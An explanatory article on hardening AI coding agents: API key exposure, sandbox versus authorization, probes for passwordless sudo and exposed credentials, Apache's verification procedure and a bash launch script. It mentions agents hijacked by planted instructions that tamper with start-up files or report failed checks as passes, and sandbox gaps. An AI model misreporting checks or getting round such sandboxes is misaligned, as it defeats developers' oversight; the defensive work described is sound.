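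An expiry of one hour wouldn't have prevented that first use. But most of the bots started by looking up the key's owner through Amazon, and about half of the IP addresses made no further requests. The OpenAI keys were used in small bursts and then not at all for several weeks. About a month after the researchers published the last image, somebody emptied the account in less than a day. The researchers speculate that thieves resold the keys in between. A key that expired after a day would have been useless before the account was emptied, so a short lifetime can prevent much of the later damage but not a fast attack.

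Just 143 requests emptied the account. They used more than 18 million input tokens, an average of over 125,000 each. A limit on the number of requests would probably have done little, so the cap should be on spending. A prepaid balance with automatic top-ups turned off is a simple way to set one. Cloud providers' budget tools are often weaker because many only send an alert, and billing figures can arrive hours late.

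Some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys in the second round had restricted permissions, and nobody used those keys for a request that consumed tokens. The researchers conclude that the bots can tell restricted keys from open ones. This supports narrow permissions, but the evidence comes from bots that search public images for keys they can easily exploit. An attacker who has taken over an agent in a particular company's project may settle for whatever that agent can reach.

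### Whether isolation solves authorization

*Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, by the co-founder and chief executive of Permit.io, argues that developers confuse isolation with authorization. Isolation limits how far a malicious process can move on a machine, while authorization limits what it can do through services that accept its credentials. An agent in a perfect sandbox can still deploy a bad release if it has a token that permits deployment.

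In September 2026, the security company BeyondTrust described flaws in AgentCore, an Amazon service for running agents, that could let attackers run commands in its sandbox and read temporary cloud credentials there. The sandbox remained isolated from the rest of the system. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, the damage depended on what the attached role permitted. BeyondTrust recommends attaching no role when the code doesn't need Amazon's services, and one with narrow permissions when it does.

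Permit.io sells authorization software, and BeyondTrust sells tools for managing privileged access. Docker and Cloudflare sell sandboxes, and both present credential brokers as part of the answer. Each company emphasises the part of the problem that its product addresses. The distinction is still correct, and a developer can confirm it by giving a sandboxed agent a token and seeing what the service lets the agent do.

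Permit.io's chief executive goes further and proposes that agents start with no standing permissions. A policy service would decide on each action based on the developer's own rights, the task and the time. Ordinary reads would need no approval, while a person would have to approve each specific request to merge code or read a secret. People would see fewer prompts, which could reduce approval fatigue. But the proposal lists `cat`, which displays a file, as a low-risk command, even though that file could contain cloud keys. The policy service would have to consider both the command and the file it would read.

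Authorization also depends on first hiding the developer's own credentials from the agent. If the agent can read the developer's GitHub token, it can contact GitHub directly, and its requests may bypass a policy service that checks only the harness's tool calls.

After that, a single developer can get most of the benefit from controls that GitHub and Amazon already provide, such as a token limited to one repository, a protected main branch and a role with few permissions. A separate policy service makes more sense for a company with many agents, because the company may need rules that these controls can't express and a central record of who approved each action.

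## Testing the floor automatically

A developer who sets up the privilege floor also needs to notice if it later fails. An upgrade can restore a setuid program, or a colleague can add the agent's account to the `docker` group, and neither change would show up in the agent's normal work. A script can check for such changes by reading the machine's configuration or by attempting the forbidden action, and each method catches changes the other misses.

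### Reading the configuration or trying the action

*Ensure Users Re-Authenticate for Privilege Escalation*, a rule from the monitoring software company Datadog, is a typical configuration check. It requires that neither `NOPASSWD` nor `!authenticate` appear in `/etc/sudoers` or in the files in `/etc/sudoers.d`. Datadog also supplies a script that comments out any offending lines.

A check like this is quick and shows which line to change, but it finds only what its author thought of. Datadog's repair script looks for `NOPASSWD` with a space in front of it. For a monitoring account, van Elst (2014), in *Check if passwordless sudo can be used in a bash script*, recommends a rule that has an equals sign there instead:

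```
nagios  ALL=NOPASSWD:  /var/ossec/bin/list_agents -n
```

Sudo accepts both spellings, so the repair script would leave this rule in place. If the rule ended in `ALL` instead of naming one monitoring program, the account would have full root access. The probe `sudo -n true` would detect that however the rule was spelled.

The same probe misses van Elst's rule because the rule doesn't cover `true`. Datadog's search would find the rule if it had a space before `NOPASSWD`. Similarly, `docker info` fails while the daemon is stopped, so an account in the `docker` group looks safe until somebody starts the daemon. Checking the account's groups reveals the problem whether or not the daemon is running.

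A session's behavior can also differ from its settings. Apache's setup adds a status line to Claude Code that shows `[sandbox]` when the settings turn the sandbox on. *RFC-AI-0002* (Potiuk, 2026), the design document for that setup, explains that the status line doesn't detect command-line options, so it still shows `[sandbox]` in a session started with the protection switched off. A probe inside that session would be able to read the credentials.

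It therefore makes sense to use both methods. If they disagree, somebody should find out why before trusting either.

### What makes a probe trustworthy

A probe needs to run with the same account, environment, groups and sandbox as the agent's tools. A harness can run tools in several contexts, so one run may not be enough. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, covers shell commands but not file tools or excluded commands, so each of the three needs its own probe.

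The syntax of a command can determine whether it runs in the sandbox. Apache excludes the GitHub CLI, `gh`, from the sandbox, but found that the exclusion applies only if the whole command consists of `cd` and `gh` calls. Adding a pipe or redirecting the output to a file puts `gh` back in the sandbox. If a tester discards the output of `gh auth status` by redirecting it, the command would therefore run in the sandbox and fail, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the agent can't use the GitHub login.

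A separate account makes this easier, since every context runs under it.

Each probe needs three possible outcomes: the system refused the action, the system allowed it, or the result is unknown. Without the third, a missing program or a typo counts as a refusal, so a broken probe passes. Van Elst's script for the monitoring system Nagios reports UNKNOWN and exits with status 3 if its `sudo -n` command fails for any reason. Nagios displays that status separately from good and bad results. A launch script should treat an unknown result as a failure.

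The probe should check whether it obtained a file's actual contents, which requires having the expected contents to compare against. It should ignore the wording of the error, which differs between Linux and macOS for the same refusal. Testing only whether a file is readable or exists can also mislead. According to Apache, the Linux sandbox may put a placeholder where a hidden file would be. The placeholder behaves like an empty file, so a readability test succeeds even though the real contents are out of reach. On a Mac, an existence test can succeed for a file that the sandbox won't let the agent read.

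This is one reason to plant a dummy secret. Another is that an attempt to read `~/.aws/credentials` also fails on a machine that never had the file, so the failure isn't evidence that the protection works. The developer knows the dummy exists, and the probe can safely read all of it.

The protection under test must be the only thing stopping the agent from reading the dummy. Suppose the developer relies on a closed home directory and creates the dummy with mode 600, which lets only its owner read it. If the home directory is later opened to everyone, the agent still can't read the dummy, so the probe passes while other files in the directory are exposed. With mode 644, only the closed directory protects the dummy, so the probe fails if the directory is opened.

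A set of probes also needs at least one action that must succeed, because otherwise a sandbox too broken to run anything would pass every test. Apache's procedure reads a file in the project's `.git` folder and writes a temporary file, and both should work. Apache added this check because of a bug in which the settings allowed reading the project but the sandbox blocked it.

Finally, every probe should follow the same rule as the variable scan and never print a secret's value.

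### Apache's verification procedure

The procedure that Apache documented in May 2026 consisted of three commands for the agent's shell tool, each of which should fail or print nothing:

```
cat ~/.aws/credentials
echo $AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID
curl https://example.com
```

The first command fails on a machine without an Amazon login, whether or not the sandbox works. On a machine with one, it prints the keys if the sandbox is broken, causing the leak it was meant to detect. Apache also told readers to expect a "permission denied" message, although its companion document explains that Linux gives a different one.

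The second command checks only one variable name, so an agent with production credentials in `DATABASE_URL` would pass. The command's output is also empty whether the filter removed the variable or the developer never set it.

A permission rule blocks the third command because it begins with `curl`, so the command doesn't test the sandbox's network limit. Apache calls such rules advisory, so a refusal doesn't show that the agent is unable to send data. Network access is not part of the privilege floor, but a developer could easily mistake this result for proof that a stolen key can't leave the machine.

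By November 2026, Apache had corrected most of this. The new version warns against printing a credential file to test whether it is protected. It uses `test -r`, which checks whether a file is readable without showing its contents, and lists only variable names. In a longer version, which Claude works through from a prompt, Claude also looks for an existing file in the developer's home directory that no rule opens, such as a shell start-up file. If the sandboxed command can't read that file, the sandbox is blocking access. If Claude finds no such file, the result is "inconclusive", and the developer has to list the files from an ordinary terminal.

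| Criterion | May 2026 | November 2026, longer version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests every context | Shell tool only | Shell tool only; checks the rules for file tools by reading the settings |
| Has a third outcome | No | Yes |
| Judges by effect | Partly; expects a particular message | Yes, and recognises placeholders |
| Uses a file known to exist | No | Yes |
| Keeps values hidden | No | Mostly |
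| Doesn't rely on the agent's report | No | Only where the developer checks from a terminal |

"Mostly" is in the table because the command that lists variable names, `env | cut -d= -f1`, works line by line, printing the part before the first equals sign or the whole line if there is none. A private key stored in a variable usually spans many lines without an equals sign, so the command would print most of the key. Bash's `compgen -e` prints only the names.

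Corrections also take time to reach every copy of a procedure. Potiuk's design document, last updated on 19 September 2026, still gives the three original commands. Anyone who runs them on a machine with a broken sandbox will send their Amazon keys to the model.

### A launch script

The following script is for Linux. It assumes the separate `agent` account, the `work` group and the project folder `/srv/work` from the earlier example. The developer first plants the dummy secret:

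```
echo not-a-real-key > /home/dev/floor-dummy
chmod 644 /home/dev/floor-dummy
```

An administrator then installs this file as `/usr/local/bin/agent-start`, owned by root and with mode 755:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
# Start this as the developer.
# Exit status: 2 = a check failed, 3 = a check could not tell.
self=/usr/local/bin/agent-start
dummy=/home/dev/floor-dummy
text=not-a-real-key

# Part 1, as the developer: confirm that the dummy secret exists, then
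# switch to the agent's account with an almost empty environment.
if [ "$1" != as-agent ]; then
  if [ "$(cat "$dummy" 2>/dev/null)" != "$text" ]; then
    echo "UNKNOWN file: no dummy secret at $dummy"
    exit 3
  fi
  exec sudo -u agent env -i HOME=/home/agent USER=agent TERM="$TERM" \
    LANG="$LANG" PATH=/usr/local/bin:/usr/bin:/bin "$self" as-agent
fi

# Part 2, as the agent: print each result and remember the worst.
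code=0
result() {
  printf '%-8s%s\n' "$1" "$2"
  case $1 in
    FAIL) code=2 ;;
    UNKNOWN) [ "$code" = 2 ] || code=3 ;;
  esac
}

# Compare a list of names ($2) with the names allowed on it ($3).
only() {
  local name extra=
  for name in $2; do
    case " $3 " in *" $name "*) ;; *) extra+=" $name" ;; esac
  done
  if [ -z "$2" ]; then result UNKNOWN "$1: no list"
  elif [ -n "$extra" ]; then result FAIL "$1:$extra"
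  else result PASS "$1"; fi
}

# Sudo: clear cached passwords, then try to run and to list commands.
sudo -K
sudo -n true >/dev/null 2>&1; run=$?
sudo -n -l >/dev/null 2>&1; list=$?
case "$run $list" in
  "0 "*|*" 0") result FAIL "sudo: works without a password" ;;
  "1 1") result PASS "sudo" ;;
  *) result UNKNOWN "sudo: exit status $run and $list" ;;
esac

# Executables: setuid programs must have no effect in the session.
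start="setpriv --no-new-privs"
$start grep -q '^NoNewPrivs:[[:space:]]*1$' /proc/self/status
case $? in
  0) result PASS "executables" ;;
  1) result FAIL "executables: setuid programs still work" ;;
  *) result UNKNOWN "executables: cannot read the flag" ;;
esac

# Groups and variables: anything not listed here is a failure.
only groups "$(id -nG)" "agent work"
only variables "$(compgen -e)" "HOME USER TERM LANG PATH PWD OLDPWD SHLVL _"

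# Files: read something permitted, then try the dummy secret.
if ! cat "$self" >/dev/null 2>&1; then
  result UNKNOWN "file: cannot read any file"
elif [ "$(cat "$dummy" 2>/dev/null)" = "$text" ]; then
  result FAIL "file: the agent can read $dummy"
else result PASS "file"; fi

# Files: look for logins that have collected in the agent's own home.
for f in .aws .azure .kube .netrc .config/gh .config/gcloud; do
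  [ ! -e ~/"$f" ] || result FAIL "file: login in ~/$f"
done

if [ "$code" != 0 ]; then echo "Agent not started."; exit "$code"; fi
cd /srv/work && exec $start claude
```

The script switches accounts through `sudo`, so the developer normally types a password. An exit status of 1 from the sudo probe can mean that sudo's rules file is broken, but a broken file would already have stopped the script at the account switch. The probe runs before `setpriv` sets the `no_new_privs` flag, because that flag would hide a passwordless rule.

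Running the checks with `env -i` avoids the login shell that `sudo -i` would start. A login shell reads the start-up files in the agent's home directory. The agent owns those files, so a hijacked agent could have changed them in an earlier session to interfere with the checks. For the same reason, `PATH` lists only system folders, so the script can't run a fake `sudo` or `id` that the agent has put in its own folders.

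The check on executables reads the flag from the kernel instead of running a setuid program. It starts `grep` the same way the last line starts Claude Code, so both processes get the same flag. Searching the whole disk for setuid programs would be too slow to do at every launch, so that search can run on a schedule.

The last line uses `exec` to replace the script with the agent, so the agent starts with the same account, groups and environment that the script has just tested. The harness can still add environment variables for its commands, so the developer should also run the variable scan once through the agent's shell tool. The script doesn't look for the harness's own login to the model service, which remains a documented exception.

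A Mac has neither `setpriv` nor `/proc`, so the check on executables has to go, and the list of expected groups will be longer.

On a machine where two checks fail, the output could be:

```
PASS    sudo
PASS    executables
FAIL    groups: docker
PASS    variables
FAIL    file: the agent can read /home/dev/floor-dummy
Agent not started.
```

Perhaps a colleague added the agent to the `docker` group so that it could run container tests, and the developer opened the home directory to share a folder. These commands undo both changes:

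```
sudo gpasswd -d agent docker
chmod 700 /home/dev
```

The developer should fix the `docker` group membership first, since root access through Docker would make the home directory's mode irrelevant. Each launch rereads the group list, so the next run of the script should pass. The developer should also stop any running agent, because it keeps its old groups.

A failed check shows that the agent could have used the access, but not whether it did. If the agent has worked on untrusted code while it had that access, the developer should still replace the credentials it could reach.

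The script is worth testing before a developer relies on it, and the test takes only a minute. The developer can loosen the permissions on the home directory, run the script to confirm that it reports a failure, and then restore the permissions.

### What a pass does not prove

A pass covers only the actions the script tried, when it ran. The script looks for logins in six places in the agent's home directory, so it will miss tokens stored elsewhere. It also doesn't search the project, so an agent can pass and then find a production password in a `.env` file. A separate secret scanner can cover the project, including old commits.

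Even if every test passes, the agent could still get root through a kernel flaw or a root service that the script doesn't check. Passing also doesn't limit what the agent can do with access the developer gave it on purpose, such as a token it uses through a broker.

Access can also change after the agent starts. If the developer logs in to a cloud tool from the agent's account during the session, the check at the next launch will detect the login, but the current session will continue with it.

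### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

Both versions of Apache's procedure run through the agent, and in the longer one Claude decides whether each check passed. Using the agent makes it easy to run the commands in the right context, and Apache asks for evidence such as the command's output. But a model can skip a command, misread its result or summarise eleven passes and one failure as success. If the agent is already following a planted instruction, its report may be deliberately false. In each of these cases, the report would look the same to the reader as one where every check had passed.

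A program outside the session should decide instead. Bernstein tests its environment filter this way, without involving a model. The test sets `DATABASE_URL` and a made-up API key that the filter should let through. It then replaces the function that starts an agent with a stand-in that records the environment it receives. The test passes only if the database variable is missing and the API key is present, so a filter that removes everything fails. However, the test doesn't start a real agent, so it can't detect a variable that a settings file later restores.

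Some contexts are hard to test without the agent, such as Claude Code's file tools on a shared account. The developer can ask the agent to open the dummy secret with its Read tool, then search the session's log from an ordinary terminal. If the log contains the dummy's text, the protection failed. If the log shows the attempt and a refusal, the protection probably worked. If the log shows no attempt, the result is unknown, whatever the agent says.

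### Who runs the check, and when

The agent must not be able to change the check. *Admin Hardening Options* distinguishes protections that depend on people following the setup from those an administrator enforces. Its sandbox keeps the administrator's scripts in a folder the agent can't modify. It also hardcodes the folder's path in a script instead of reading it from an environment variable, which an agent could change to point elsewhere. The launch script likewise hardcodes its own path and the dummy's.

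A root-owned script protects less when the agent and the developer share an account. The agent can't edit the script, but it can edit the developer's shell settings so that the usual command starts something else. Even with separate accounts, a developer with `sudo` rights can start the agent directly and skip the checks. The script keeps developers from forgetting the checks, but a company that also wants to prevent deliberate skipping has to control who may start programs under the agent's account.

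Running the check at every launch takes little time and catches access that somebody restored since the last session. Refusing to start the agent when the check fails is unpopular, but a warning is easy to ignore when someone is busy. A launcher in Apache Magpie's *tools/agent-isolation/* similarly refuses to start the Goose coding agent if the program that sets up its sandbox is missing.

The full set of checks, including those inside the harness, should also run after every upgrade, because a new version can change what a setting does. Apache used to limit this risk by fixing Claude Code at one version, which gave people time to review changes. It later switched to always installing the latest version, because old versions lack security fixes. Its verification now stops if the installed version is below a set minimum. This seems the better choice for a tool whose security changes so often,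 but changes in behaviour now arrive without review, and only testing will reveal them. Potiuk acknowledges that someone has to remember to do this testing. A launch script could store the last tested version and require the full set of checks when the version changes.

Slower checks, such as the search for setuid programs and a review of the sudo rules, can run weekly. Apache's tools remind users once a week by default, and also after an upgrade that changes the setup's own files. People can ignore the reminder indefinitely because it never blocks work, whereas a scheduled job run by root doesn't depend on them to act.

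The scheduled job should report problems and leave repairs to a person, because an automatic repair can remove too much access. Datadog's repair script, for example, comments out the whole sudo rule instead of deleting only the word `NOPASSWD`, so the account loses the sudo access that rule granted. On a cloud server with a single account, that could remove the only way to become root.

The exit status is enough for a central monitoring system at a company with many machines. Statuses 2 and 3 in the launch script match Nagios's codes for critical and unknown results. Each report should include the date and the versions of the script and the harness. A machine that stops reporting should count as unknown, because somebody may have removed the check.

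Linux's audit system can record every program that a particular account starts, so an administrator can also check the log for agent sessions with no matching run of the launcher script. *Admin Hardening Options* points out that this works only if the agent has its own account, since otherwise the log doesn't show whether the agent or the developer started a program.

### When security software flags the check

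Attackers who break into a Linux machine often run `sudo -n true` to find out whether they can become root. Elastic's detection rule *Passwordless Sudo Probing* raises an alert when any account runs `sudo` with the `-n` option and the argument `true`. The rule runs every five minutes and rates the event as low severity. It can use data from several security products, including CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, but it covers only Linux.

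The launch script triggers this rule every time. If 50 developers each start an agent eight times a day, the rule matches 400 times a day. A security team that doesn't know about the script may isolate a developer's laptop or, more likely, stop reading the alerts. Rewording the probe to avoid matching the rule would be a mistake, because it would hide the check from the people who need to know about it.

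Before installing the script, the developer or administrator should tell the security team about it and include the details Elastic advises analysts to verify: the parent process, the user, the script's location and the timing. For this script, the parent process is Bash running `/usr/local/bin/agent-start`, the user is `agent`, and the event comes seconds after a developer switches to that account.

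The security team can then add an exception for that combination, but it should not exempt every `sudo -n true` from the `agent` account. An agent that runs the command mid-session may be following a planted instruction, and the team will want to see that alert.
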